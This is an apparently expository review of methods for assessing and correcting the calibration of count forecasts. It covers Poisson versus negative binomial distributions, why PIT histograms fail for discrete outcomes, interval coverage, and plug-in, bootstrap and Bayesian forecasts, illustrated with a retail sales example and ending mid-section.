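# Checking and correcting the calibration of probability forecasts for counts

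## Count forecasts and what it means for them to be calibrated

A count forecast gives a probability for each value a count could take, such as 0, 1 or 2. Shops use these forecasts to predict how many units of a product they will sell tomorrow, and health agencies use them to predict how many cases of a disease doctors will report next week. Count forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often each count occurs. If a forecaster gives "no cases" a 20 percent chance in many weeks, about a fifth of those weeks should have no cases. Statisticians check calibration by comparing many past forecasts with the outcomes. If the two don't match, statisticians can often adjust later forecasts to make them better calibrated.

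Most methods for checking and correcting calibration were developed for continuous quantities such as temperature and wind speed. Small counts need their own versions. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, points out that companies now store and process their data at ever finer granularity, which yields series with lower and lower counts, and that approximations suited to continuous distributions don't work for such series. For example, a product that sells an average of 0.4 units a day sells nothing on most days, but a normal distribution with mean and variance 0.4 would put about a quarter of its probability on sales below zero.

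### Distributions on the whole numbers

Write f(k) for the probability that a forecast gives to the count k. The full list f(0), f(1), f(2), ... is the probability mass function (PMF), and its entries add up to 1. Adding only the entries up to k gives the cumulative distribution function (CDF),

F(k) = f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(k),

which is the forecast probability of a count of k or fewer. For a continuous quantity the CDF climbs smoothly. For a count it jumps by f(k) at each whole number k and stays flat in between.

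R Documentation's *The Negative Binomial Distribution*, a manual page for the statistical software R, defines the quantile at level p as the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. The median is the quantile at level 0.5. Because F rises in jumps, a range of levels shares one quantile, and a count forecast usually puts more than 90 percent of its probability at or below its 90 percent quantile.

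The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, a model for the number of events in a given stretch of time. Its PMF is

f(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

with a single parameter λ. NIST's *Poisson Distribution*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the mean as λ and the standard deviation as √λ, so the variance is λ as well. A forecaster who settles on a Poisson distribution and picks its mean has therefore picked its spread too, whether or not the data agree.

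Often they don't. Overdispersion is the name for counts that vary more than the forecast distribution allows, and the common remedy is the negative binomial distribution. It has a mean μ and a second parameter, the size s, and its variance is μ + μ²/s. A small size means a lot of extra variance; as the size grows, the extra term shrinks and the distribution approaches the Poisson. With p = s/(s + μ), the PMF is

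f(k) = Γ(k + s) / (Γ(s) k!) × p^s (1 − p)^k,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

R Documentation also gives a way to arrive at the formula that is more helpful than the formula itself. A mean is drawn at random from a gamma distribution (a distribution on the positive numbers), and then a count is drawn from a Poisson distribution with that mean. Daily sales of a product with good days and bad days behave roughly like this. They vary partly because Poisson counts scatter around the day's mean, which contributes μ to the variance, and partly because the mean itself changes from day to day, which contributes μ²/s.

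### A forecast with the right mean and the wrong spread

*Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016), a talk about forecasting the daily sales of single products in single stores, gives an example simple enough to use with every method for counts. The forecast every day is a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4, but sales follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 0.4 and size 0.2. The negative binomial has p = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so the true chance of selling nothing is (1/3)^0.2 = 0.803, while the forecast chance is e^(−0.4) = 0.670. The other entries follow from the formulas for the two distributions.

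| Count k | Forecast f(k), Poisson | True f(k), negative binomial | Forecast F(k) | True F(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.670 | 0.803 | 0.670 | 0.803 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.107 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.992 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| 4 or more | 0.001 | 0.026 | 1 | 1 |

Since the means agree, the forecast gets total sales over a long period about right. But the variance is 0.4 for the Poisson distribution and 0.4 + 0.4²/0.2 = 1.2 for the negative binomial. The forecast has too little probability on zero, too much on one and two units, and far too little on anything larger. Under the Poisson forecast, a day with four or more sales should come about once in 1,300 days, but it actually comes about once in 38.

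A check of point forecasts, meaning single best guesses, would miss all of this. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Both distributions have mean 0.4 and median 0, so they give the same guess under either criterion. They also share a 90 percent quantile of 1 and a 95 percent quantile of 2, but the 99 percent quantile is 2 for the Poisson and 5 for the negative binomial. Suppose a shop refills its shelf every night and wants to run short on no more than one day in a hundred. Using the Poisson forecast, it would stock two units, but if demand followed the negative binomial, it would run short about one day in twenty.

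The mismatch is realistic. Kolassa also compared forecasting methods on daily sales from two European retailers, with 1,000 series from each. Poisson regression, in which the Poisson mean depends on things like price, weekday and the Christmas season, clearly performed badly because it could not capture the overdispersion. Negative binomial regression did better, but every method still gave high sales too little probability.

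### Calibration and sharpness

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) starts from an informal idea of calibration: nobody should be able to tell the real outcomes from numbers drawn at random from the forecasts. The Poisson forecast fails this test badly. If a computer draws 1,000 counts from the forecast distribution, its list will contain about 670 zeros and perhaps one count of four or more, whereas a record of 1,000 days of sales will contain about 803 zeros and 26 counts of four or more. With only ten days, the comparison would show little, since one should expect about seven zeros in the computer's list and eight in the record. Calibration concerns many forecasts taken together, so a single surprising day is weak evidence of miscalibration. The comparison also works when the forecast changes daily, as most real forecasts do, if the computer draws one count from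 each day's distribution.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition of calibration for events that either happen or don't. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events given a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time in the long run, and likewise for other probabilities. The definition does not refer to a "true" probability of rain on a particular day, which nobody can observe. In the sales example, the true distribution is known only because Kolassa chose it, whereas a real shop has only its forecasts and sales records.

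Dawid also noticed that a forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts rain in Denver by quoting its long-run frequency every day will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

Such a forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates the difference with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a state of the weather μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ each time and issued that second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued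 the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 90.0 percent of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7 percent, so their coverage was nearly the same. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 units wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal ones. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions available subject to calibration.

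The same thing happens with counts, as the gamma construction of the negative binomial shows. Suppose the mean of the product's daily sales varies from day to day, following a gamma distribution with shape 0.2 and scale 2. Over many days, the sales then follow the negative binomial distribution in the table. A forecaster who knows each day's mean can issue a Poisson distribution with that mean. On more than a third of the days, the mean is below 0.01, and the forecaster can be nearly certain that nothing will sell. These Poisson forecasts are calibrated, and their variance averages 0.4. A forecaster who knows only the long-run record can issue the negative binomial distribution every day. That forecast is also calibrated, but its variance is 1.2.

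The unchanging Poisson forecast with mean 0.4 also has a variance of 0.4. Measured by variance, it is exactly as sharp as the forecasts of someone who knows each day's mean, even though it uses no knowledge about particular days. Calibration therefore has to come before sharpness, because a narrow forecast distribution may reflect either good information or overconfidence, and we can't tell which from its width alone.

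### From weather to counts

The modern approach goes back to *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), which set out the prequential approach to statistics, where a method is judged by the sequence of forecasts it produces. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) later stated the underlying principle that any criterion for assessing a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy that generated the forecasts. The same checks therefore apply to a Bayesian model, a frequentist model or a shop manager's judgment, provided that each gives a probability for every count.

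Bayesian forecasts still need checking, even though Dawid proved in an earlier paper that a Bayesian whose probabilities are coherent (they obey the rules of probability) and who sees each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Dawid saw this as an embarrassment for the theory, since well-calibrated forecasts are rare in practice and no realistic forecaster feels so sure. The certainty assumes that the model is right. If the model includes the true distribution and the prior does not exclude it, the forecasts will, under mild conditions, become calibrated. A Poisson model of the sales example does not include the true distribution, and no amount of Bayesian updating of λ will produce a variance of 1.2 from a mean of 0.4.

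Dawid also proposed a check for forecasts of continuous quantities, based on the probability integral transform (PIT), the value of the forecast CDF at the observed outcome. By 2007 it was the standard tool. Gneiting and colleagues showed that forecasters who were far from ideal could pass it, distinguished several kinds of calibration that people had treated as one, and added further plots and scores. They tried these on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. However, their theory assumed continuous CDFs, and the CDF of a count rises in steps.

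Two years later, Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) adapted the PIT to counts in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*. They also proposed a set of scores and a diagram that compares predicted with observed frequencies. They applied all three to regression models of patent counts and Bayesian models of larynx cancer cases in Germany. In epidemiology, incidence and prevalence are often counts, so *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) refers its readers to the 2009 methods. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019) used a PIT modified for counts to evaluate forecasts of weekly Ebola cases in Sierra Leone. Resin and colleagues still describe the literature on calibration for counts as small and specialised. They place counts midway between classification, where the outcome is one of a few categories, and regression, where it can be any number.

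### The order of work

To check a set of count forecasts, an analyst first obtains the forecast PMF for each observation from a model that was not fitted to that observation. The analyst then plots the results, because the shape of a misfit hints at its cause. Too few predicted zeros together with too few predicted large counts, as in the sales example, suggest overdispersion. A formal test then helps to judge whether chance alone could have produced the pattern. With enough data, a test will detect deviations too small to matter, so the analyst also measures the size of the miscalibration.

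The last step is correction, which is simple in principle for a single event. Dawid describes a common suggestion that if it rains on only 20 percent of the days for which a forecaster quotes 30 percent, the listener might do best to treat a quoted 30 percent as 20 percent. Correcting a count forecast takes more care because raising the probability of zero, for example, means lowering the probability of other counts, and the analyst has to decide which ones.

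## Why checks made for continuous outcomes fail on counts

Dawid's check for continuous forecasts uses the fact that if the outcome Y follows the forecast distribution, and the forecast CDF F is continuous, then the PIT value F(Y) is uniform, or equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst can therefore compute F(Y) for several hundred forecasts, draw a histogram and check whether the bars are about the same height. This works even if every forecast was a different distribution. For counts, F(Y) is not uniform, so even a perfect forecast can produce a very uneven histogram.

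### The theorem, and the step that breaks

A uniform F(Y) is one for which Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = u at every u between 0 and 1. To prove this for a continuous F, fix some u. Since F climbs from 0 to 1 without jumping, it must pass through u on the way. Let y be the largest value with F(y) = u. Because F never decreases, F(Y) ≤ u happens exactly when Y ≤ y, and so

Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ y) = F(y) = u.

The proof needs a y at which F equals u, and for a count there usually isn't one. The CDF of a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4 jumps from 0 to 0.670 at zero and from there to 0.938 at one, so it never equals 0.8. The best substitute is the largest count k with F(k) ≤ u. It is still true that F(Y) ≤ u happens exactly when Y ≤ k, but now

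Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = F(k) ≤ u,

and the two sides are equal only if u is itself one of the values F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, the tops of the steps. Everywhere else the probability is too low, and below F(0) it is zero. Yang (2019), in *Diagnostics for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, gives this result as a lemma. The error always has the same sign, so PIT values of correctly forecast counts run higher than uniform ones.

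### A perfect forecast with a bad histogram

Suppose the shop's Poisson forecast with mean 0.4 is correct, so daily sales follow that distribution. F(Y) can then only be 0.670, 0.938, 0.992 or one of the discrete values between 0.992 and 1. The table shows the long-run histogram of F(Y), with ten bars, for this case and for the same forecast when sales follow the negative binomial distribution instead.

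| PIT value | Uniform | Poisson forecast, Poisson sales | Poisson forecast, negative binomial sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 (six bars) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% | 67.0% | 80.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 (two bars) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 33.0% | 19.7% |

Both histograms look bad in much the same way. An analyst who read the correct forecast's histogram as if sales were continuous would see PIT values averaging 0.76 instead of 0.5, conclude that sales keep exceeding the forecast, and raise a forecast that needed no change.

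The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard formal test of uniformity, also fails. It uses the largest gap between u and the share of PIT values at or below u. No PIT value here can be smaller than 0.670, so the largest gap is at least 0.670 whatever the shop sells. That is enough to reject uniformity at the usual 5 percent level after four days. In a long record, the largest gap settles at 0.670 for both the correct forecast and the wrong one, so the test statistic doesn't distinguish between them.

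Real forecasts usually change from day to day, which spreads the PIT values over more points but doesn't make them uniform. Kolassa warns that the PIT stays discrete under a correct forecast when the forecast distribution is the same every time. When the distribution varies, the chance that F(Y) is at most u is still u or lower on each day, so the average over days is also u or lower. If the product's mean is 0.4 on half the days and 1 on the other half, and the forecaster knows which days are which, only 18 percent of PIT values will fall at or below 0.5. Yang simulated data from a Poisson regression and computed the PIT values from the same model. They were far from uniform, while the same exercise with a gamma regression, whose outcomes are continuous, gave values that looked uniform.

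Older diagnostics for regression models have the same problem. A Pearson residual is the outcome minus its predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation, and analysts often compare such residuals with a standard normal distribution. Under the correct Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, a day without sales gives −0.63, a day with one sale gives 0.95 and a day with two gives 2.53. About 6 percent of days would have a residual of 2.5 or more, ten times the share under a normal distribution. Yang points out that collecting more data doesn't help, because the discrepancy depends on how large the counts are.

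Developers of forecasting software know this problem well. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the PIT of integer outcomes is not uniform even for ideal forecasts, and offers a randomised PIT instead. Applied work sometimes keeps the continuous version and adds a caveat. *Bayesian Statistical Inversion for High-Dimensional Computer Model Output and Spatially Distributed Counts* (2025) uses PIT histograms to check a Poisson model of satellite data, but notes that the steps in the CDF prevent the values from being uniform. Whether using the continuous version is harmless depends on the size of the counts.

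### Intervals that cannot have the coverage they are named for

The same jumps affect prediction intervals. A central 90 percent interval runs from the 5 percent quantile to the 95 percent quantile, and for a continuous forecast it leaves out exactly 5 percent on each side. For the Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, the 5 percent quantile is 0 and the 95 percent quantile is 2, because F(1) = 0.938 is just below 0.95. If the forecast is correct, the interval from 0 to 2 contains 99.2 percent of outcomes. It leaves out nothing at the lower end, since sales can't be negative, and only 0.8 percent at the upper end.

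Choosing different endpoints would not give 90 percent coverage either. An interval that starts at zero covers 67.0 percent if it ends at zero, 93.8 percent if it ends at one and 99.2 percent if it ends at two, while an interval that leaves out zero covers at most 33 percent. The attainable coverage nearest to 90 percent for this forecast is therefore 93.8 percent.

*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes that when the quantity to predict is discrete, a method may be unable to match its stated coverage exactly, even with unlimited data. Statisticians usually prefer too much coverage to too little. The review *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) describes a "conservative" method for binomial and Poisson counts that guarantees at least the stated coverage, because the theorem that fails for counts errs in only one direction. Paige (2020), in *Bayesian Multiresolution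 Modeling Of Georeferenced Data*, instead uses "fuzzy" intervals, which count an outcome at an endpoint as only partly covered, to bring coverage back to the stated level.

Ignoring attainable coverage can lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion. In the running example, where sales follow the negative binomial distribution, the interval from 0 to 2 is labelled 90 percent and contains 95.3 percent of outcomes. The forecast itself gives this interval a probability of 99.2 percent, so its intervals are too narrow, which is consistent with the true variance being three times the forecast variance. Comparing the 95.3 percent with the 90 percent label would wrongly suggest that the intervals are too wide.

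Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, avoid the need for a coverage level that the distribution can't reach. They choose a set of outcomes that matters, then estimate the probability that the next count falls in it and the uncertainty of that estimate. For the shop that stocks two units, that set is demand for three or more, and the shop can compare its forecast probability directly with the sales record.

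Another option is to keep the quantiles and loosen the requirement. Resin and colleagues call a forecast calibrated at level α if the outcome is below the forecast quantile with probability at most α, and at or below it with probability at least α. For continuous outcomes the two probabilities are the same, so both must equal α. For counts they can differ, sometimes by a lot. The Poisson forecast's 90 percent quantile is 1, and under the negative binomial distribution sales are below 1 on 80.3 percent of days and at or below 1 on 91.0 percent, so the wrong forecast passes at this level. It also passes at 95 percent. It fails at 99 percent, because sales are at or below the forecast quantile of 2 on only 95.3 percent of days, and at 70 percent, because the quantile is again 1 and sales fall below it on too many days. Checking one or two of the usual levels is therefore a poor way to find this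 kind of fault.

### When the continuous version is good enough

These problems shrink as counts grow, and the rate is easy to work out for a single fixed forecast. If u lies just below the top of a step, Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) equals the height of the previous step, so it falls short of u by almost the whole jump. The largest error in the theorem is therefore the largest jump in F, which is the largest probability the forecast gives to any single count.

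| Correct forecast | Largest single probability |
|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 0.4 | 0.670 |
| Poisson, mean 10 | 0.125 |
| Poisson, mean 100 | 0.040 |
| Negative binomial, mean 10, size 0.2 | 0.455 |

For a Poisson distribution with a large mean λ, the largest probability is about 0.4/√λ, so the mean must be four times as large to halve the error. The mean alone is not a safe guide to the error, as the last row shows. A negative binomial distribution with mean 10 and size 0.2 gives zero a probability of 46 percent, so the continuous PIT would be almost as misleading for it as for the slow-selling product.

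Even a mean of 10 is too small for the histogram to be reliable. With ten bars, a correct Poisson forecast with mean 10 produces bars ranging from 6 to 14 percent instead of 10 percent each. Apart from a tall last bar, they rise in the middle and fall towards the ends, a shape that with continuous outcomes would suggest a forecast that is too wide. With twenty bars, some are empty, because the forecast's cumulative probability can jump by 0.125 from one count to the next, enough to skip a bar of width 0.05. At a mean of 100, each of ten bars is within about four percentage points of the correct 10 percent, which is fine for a quick look.

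How much error an analyst can accept also depends on the number of forecasts, n. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 percent level rejects when the gap exceeds roughly 1.36/√n, which is 0.125 at about 120 forecasts and 0.04 at about 1,200. With more than about 120 forecasts for a Poisson mean of 10, or 1,200 for a mean of 100, the test tends to reject a correct forecast merely because its outcomes are whole numbers. A reasonable rule is to use the continuous PIT only if the largest single probability is well below both the width of a histogram bar and the chance variation in the data. Since the count versions take almost no computation, there is little reason to rely on the approximation in borderline cases.

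A related shortcut is to replace the forecast with a normal distribution and round the results to whole numbers. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019) measured how this affects accuracy in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*. In their baseline model, each unit of the current count survives to the next period with a fixed probability, and a Poisson number of new units is added. They computed forecasts from this model and from a normal model with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation, rounding the normal forecasts up. With means between 1 and 5 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, using the normal median made the mean absolute error 1.5 to 3 times as large as it had to be, and the excess was still noticeable at a mean of about 10.

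Upper quantiles improved much more slowly than medians. The normal model's 95 percent quantile was mostly too high, while its 99 and 99.5 percent quantiles were more often too low, because the true distribution has a heavier upper tail than the normal. These errors came from the approximation alone, since both models had the right parameters. Homburg and colleagues concluded that forecasters should avoid normal approximations for counts. They later extended the comparison to intervals in *A performance analysis of prediction intervals for count time series* (2021), where intervals from normal approximations again did considerably worse than those from a count model.

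### Smoothed density plots

Many analysts begin less formally than with a PIT histogram. They draw a smooth curve through the observed data and compare it by eye with similar curves for data simulated from the model. The usual curve is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every observation and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps, or bandwidth, determines how smooth the curve is.

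A smoothed density curve misrepresents counts with many zeros. In the running example, 80 percent of the bumps that make up the curve are centered at zero. If the bumps are symmetric, half of each lies below zero, so the curve places about 40 percent of its area on negative sales, and more on fractions of a unit. The curve for data simulated from the Poisson forecast also places area on these impossible values, so comparing the two curves by eye is largely a comparison of the smoothing.

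Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, suggest testing the smooth curve before relying on it. They treat the curve as a forecast, compute the PIT value of each observation under it, and check whether those values are uniform. If they aren't, the curve misrepresents the data, however good the model is. They tried this on the numbers of cockroaches caught in traps in urban apartments, which include a large excess of zeros. The default curve in a popular plotting package failed because it put too much probability on small counts and on the spaces between whole numbers. A version that stopped at zero and used narrower bumps described the larger counts well but still failed at zero, where many observations share one value.

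They recommend density curves only when the distribution is smooth or the data contain many different values. They also suggest treating it as a warning sign if any one value makes up more than 2 percent of the sample. In the sales example, 0, 1, 2 and 3 all exceed that share. The warning is stricter than it may seem, because a Poisson distribution needs a mean of about 400 before its most likely count drops to 2 percent. But it is only meant to make the analyst consider whether the data are discrete. The cockroach data had only 48 different counts below the 90 percent quantile, few enough to plot the frequency of each one separately.

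### Why not treat each count as a class

Because counts are discrete, one might treat 0, 1, 2 and so on as separate categories, like the species in an image-recognition task, and use existing methods for checking categorical forecasts. A common method is to check whether a category occurred in 30 percent of the cases where the forecast gave it a probability of 30 percent, and likewise for other probabilities. The analyst draws a reliability diagram for each category, plotting the observed frequency against the forecast probability.

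Drawing a separate diagram for each count works tolerably for zero, which is common, but badly for almost every other count. In the running example, about ten days a year will have four or more sales, far more than the Poisson forecast predicts. Roughly four of those days will have four sales, two will have five, one will have six, and the rest will be single days with higher counts. Most of the diagrams would therefore contain two events or fewer, too few to plot a frequency. Counts also have no upper limit, so the number of diagrams would be unlimited. Grouping the large counts as "four or more" fixes both problems, but it relies on the order of the counts, which the category approach was supposed to ignore.

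A simpler check from classification tests only whether the most likely category occurs as often as forecast. Resin and colleagues show how weak this check is with a forecast that gives three categories probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent when the true ones are 40, 50 and 10. The forecast passes because the first category occurs 40 percent of the time. For a slow-selling product, the most likely count is nearly always zero, so the check would not test how the forecast divides the remaining probability between one unit and ten.

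PIT-based calibration also depends on how the outcomes are ordered. Resin and colleagues define versions of it for categories without a natural order by considering every way of numbering them. They describe a forecast for three categories that is probabilistically calibrated under one numbering but not after two labels are swapped. Counts are already numbered, so this choice doesn't arise, and the versions that use every numbering don't readily extend to outcomes without an upper limit.

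For ordered categories, Säilynoja and colleagues recommend checking cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of two or fewer, instead of the probability of each category. This takes M − 1 diagrams for M possible values, which is manageable for a five-point survey answer but not for counts that may reach the hundreds. For such counts, a single summary based on F, like the one the PIT provides for continuous outcomes, is much more practical.

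## Getting the predicted probabilities from a Bayesian or a frequentist model

Checks based on F need F(y − 1), F(y) and their difference, f(y), for each observed count y, with F(−1) = 0. For example, under the Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, a day with one sale gives 0.670, 0.938 and 0.268. Software should compute f(y) from the PMF formula rather than by subtraction, because far in the upper tail both CDF values round to 1 and their difference rounds to 0. Some checks also need the rest of the PMF.

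The predicted probabilities should come from a model fitted without the outcome y. Otherwise the forecast has already been fitted to the outcome used to test it.

### Which observations to leave out

An analyst with plenty of data can fit the model to one part and forecast the rest. This takes only one fit, but the fit uses less data than the final model will. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) warn in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that this may make the check less able to detect a wrong model.

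One-step-ahead forecasts are the natural choice for a time series. The analyst fits the model to the days up to yesterday, forecasts today, adds today's count to the data and repeats. This is how a shop would use the model, and it keeps later sales from influencing earlier forecasts.

When the order of the observations doesn't matter, K-fold cross-validation uses the data more fully. The analyst splits the data into K parts, often ten, and forecasts each part from a model fitted to the others. Each fit omits 1/K of the data, but Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, consider the resulting bias typically small once K is at least ten. Leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation forecasts each observation from a model fitted to all the others. It suits small data sets, where omitting a tenth of the data would harm the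 fit, but requires one fit per observation unless the analyst has a shortcut.

The choice of what to leave out also depends on what the forecasts are for. Suppose a model gives each store its own mean. Leaving out single days tests forecasts for further days in the same stores, but a company planning to open a new store should leave out whole stores.

### Plug-in forecasts

The usual frequentist forecast is a plug-in forecast, in which the analyst estimates the parameters and puts the estimates into the distribution's formula as if they were the true values. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* defines PIT residuals from plug-in forecasts, as the CDF with estimated parameters evaluated at each observation.

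Suppose a shop has records for only five days, with two sales in total. The estimated mean is 2/5 = 0.4 sales per day. The plug-in forecast is a Poisson distribution with that mean, which gives four or more sales in a day a probability of 0.0008. But a mean of 0.2 or 0.8 could easily have produced the same record, and a mean of 0.8 would make four or more sales about twelve times as likely.

A Bayesian forecast includes this uncertainty. It starts from a prior distribution for the mean λ and updates this prior with the data to get a posterior distribution. A standard prior for the Poisson distribution is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√λ and adds little information. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* gives the posterior for x events in n days as a gamma distribution with shape x + 1/2 and rate n, which is Gamma(2.5, 5) here. Averaging the Poisson forecasts over this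 posterior gives a negative binomial distribution with mean 0.5 and size 2.5. The gamma posterior describes uncertainty about a single fixed mean, not a mean that changes from day to day.

| Forecast from five days with two sales | Mean | Variance | Pr(Y = 0) | Pr(Y > 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in Poisson | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.670 | 0.0008 |
| Poisson averaged over bootstrap estimates | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.696 | 0.0030 |
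| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.634 | 0.0056 |

The Bayesian forecast gives four or more sales seven times the probability that the plug-in forecast does. Part of the difference comes from the Bayesian forecast's higher mean, since a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5 would give a probability of 0.0018. The rest comes from averaging over λ.

We can compare the two forecasts' calibration across many hypothetical shops whose daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4, each with its own five-day record. The next day's sales exceed the plug-in forecast's 95 percent quantile in 6.6 percent of shops, although the forecasts give this an average probability of only 1.7 percent. For the Bayesian forecasts, the corresponding figures are 2.9 and 3.4 percent. Much of the plug-in forecasts' miscalibration comes from the 14 percent of shops that sold nothing in five days. Their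 estimated mean is zero, so the plug-in forecast gives a sale the next day zero probability, but a third of these shops will make one.

How much this matters depends on the length of the forecast period as well as the amount of data. If an analyst uses n days to predict the total for the next m days, the variance of the prediction error is

mλ + m²λ/n = mλ(1 + m/n).

The first term is the scatter of the future counts and the second comes from estimating λ. A plug-in forecast includes only the first. The second term is negligible when we predict one day from 500 days of data, but it doubles the variance when we predict next month's total from one month of data. Insurers face this problem when they predict how many claims are still to come. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026), which models such claims, warns that plug-in intervals will contain the outcome less often than stated.

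### Bootstrap remedies

Frequentists can allow for uncertainty in the parameter estimates with the bootstrap. They simulate many data sets from the fitted model and re-estimate the parameters on each, which shows how much the estimates vary.

The simplest way to use these estimates is to average the forecast distributions they produce. In the five-day example, this raises the probability of four or more sales from 0.0008 to 0.0030. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) illustrates the method with normal forecasts fitted to 19 past cases, where averaging also increased the variance and made the tails heavier.

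A second method, the calibration bootstrap, corrects the quantiles. For each simulated data set, the analyst simulates a new outcome and computes its PIT value under the forecast fitted to that data set. If 95 percent of these PIT values are below 0.98, the analyst uses the original forecast's 98 percent quantile as the upper 95 percent bound. According to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, this reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n², whereas simple averaging leaves it at order 1/n. In the review's simulations with gamma-distributed data, simple averaging gave no better coverage than the plug-in method. These results are for continuous outcomes. With small counts, only a few coverage levels are attainable, which limits how much shifting the quantile can achieve.

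Neither method helps a shop that has sold nothing, because every data set simulated from a mean of zero also contains only zeros.

Some problems need a bootstrap tailored to the data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) predicts how many more patients in a clinical trial will have an event such as a relapse. The method simulates an event time and a dropout time for every patient, re-estimates the parameters, and computes the distribution of the future count for the patients still at risk. The plug-in method can fail here even with unlimited data, because the number of patients to predict grows along with the number observed. Faymonville and colleagues instead use the bootstrap to put confidence intervals around their forecast probabilities, and one version also allows for uncertainty about the choice of model.

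None of these methods corrects a wrong family of distributions. If the shop's sales follow the negative binomial distribution of the running example, the true probability of four or more sales is 0.026, but even the Bayesian Poisson forecast gives only 0.0056. More data would make this error larger, because the forecast probability would fall towards 0.0008 as the posterior narrowed around 0.4.

### Averaging over posterior draws

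The five-day example has an exact solution, but most Bayesian models don't. Software instead produces a sample of parameter values θ₁, ..., θ_S from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that generates each draw from the one before. The analyst can turn these draws into a forecast by averaging the CDFs they imply,

F(k) = (1/S) × [F(k | θ₁) + ... + F(k | θ_S)],

and likewise for the PMF. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate one count from each draw and use the share of simulated counts at or below k.

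Averaging is better than simulating counts because it adds no unnecessary noise. For the five-day posterior, simulating counts takes about 29 times as many independent draws as averaging to estimate the probability of four or more sales with the same precision. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, found a similar advantage in simulations with a continuous outcome and correlated draws. By one standard measure of error, averaging over 150 draws gave a better approximation than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes.

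Simulated counts can also give an observed count zero probability. The exact five-day forecast gives five sales a probability of about 0.001, so a sample of 1,000 simulated counts has a 38 percent chance of containing no fives. If the shop then sells five units, the estimated f(5) will be zero, and a score based on the logarithm of f(y) will be infinite. If y is larger than every simulated count, F(y − 1) and F(y) both equal 1, and reweighting the draws cannot change that. Averaging avoids both problems because every Poisson distribution with a positive mean gives every count some probability.

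Simulation remains useful when the model has no formula for its CDF. The analyst can then reduce the noise by simulating several counts from each parameter draw.

### A sample of draws is itself a forecast

Sampling noise also affects calibration. Resin and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true distribution but issues a random sample from it as the forecast, giving each sampled value equal probability. The forecast is marginally calibrated, because the sampling errors cancel and each count gets the right probability on average. But it isn't auto-calibrated, because among cases with the same forecast, the outcomes don't follow the forecast distribution.

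In the sales example, suppose a forecaster knows the correct negative binomial distribution and issues ten counts drawn from it each day. On one day in nine, all ten draws are zero, so the forecast gives zero sales a probability of 1. The shop still makes a sale on 20 percent of those days, the same as on other days, because the draws carry no information about that day's sales. With thousands of draws, the error becomes small for common counts but can remain large for rare ones. A forecast that averages CDFs over a finite number of draws has the same flaw, though it is usually much smaller.

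An analyst who finds slight miscalibration in a forecast made of draws should therefore increase the number of draws before blaming the model.

### Using the data twice

Many analysts compute PIT values from the full posterior, which includes the observation they are checking. Each observation pulls its own forecast towards itself, so its PIT value moves towards one half.

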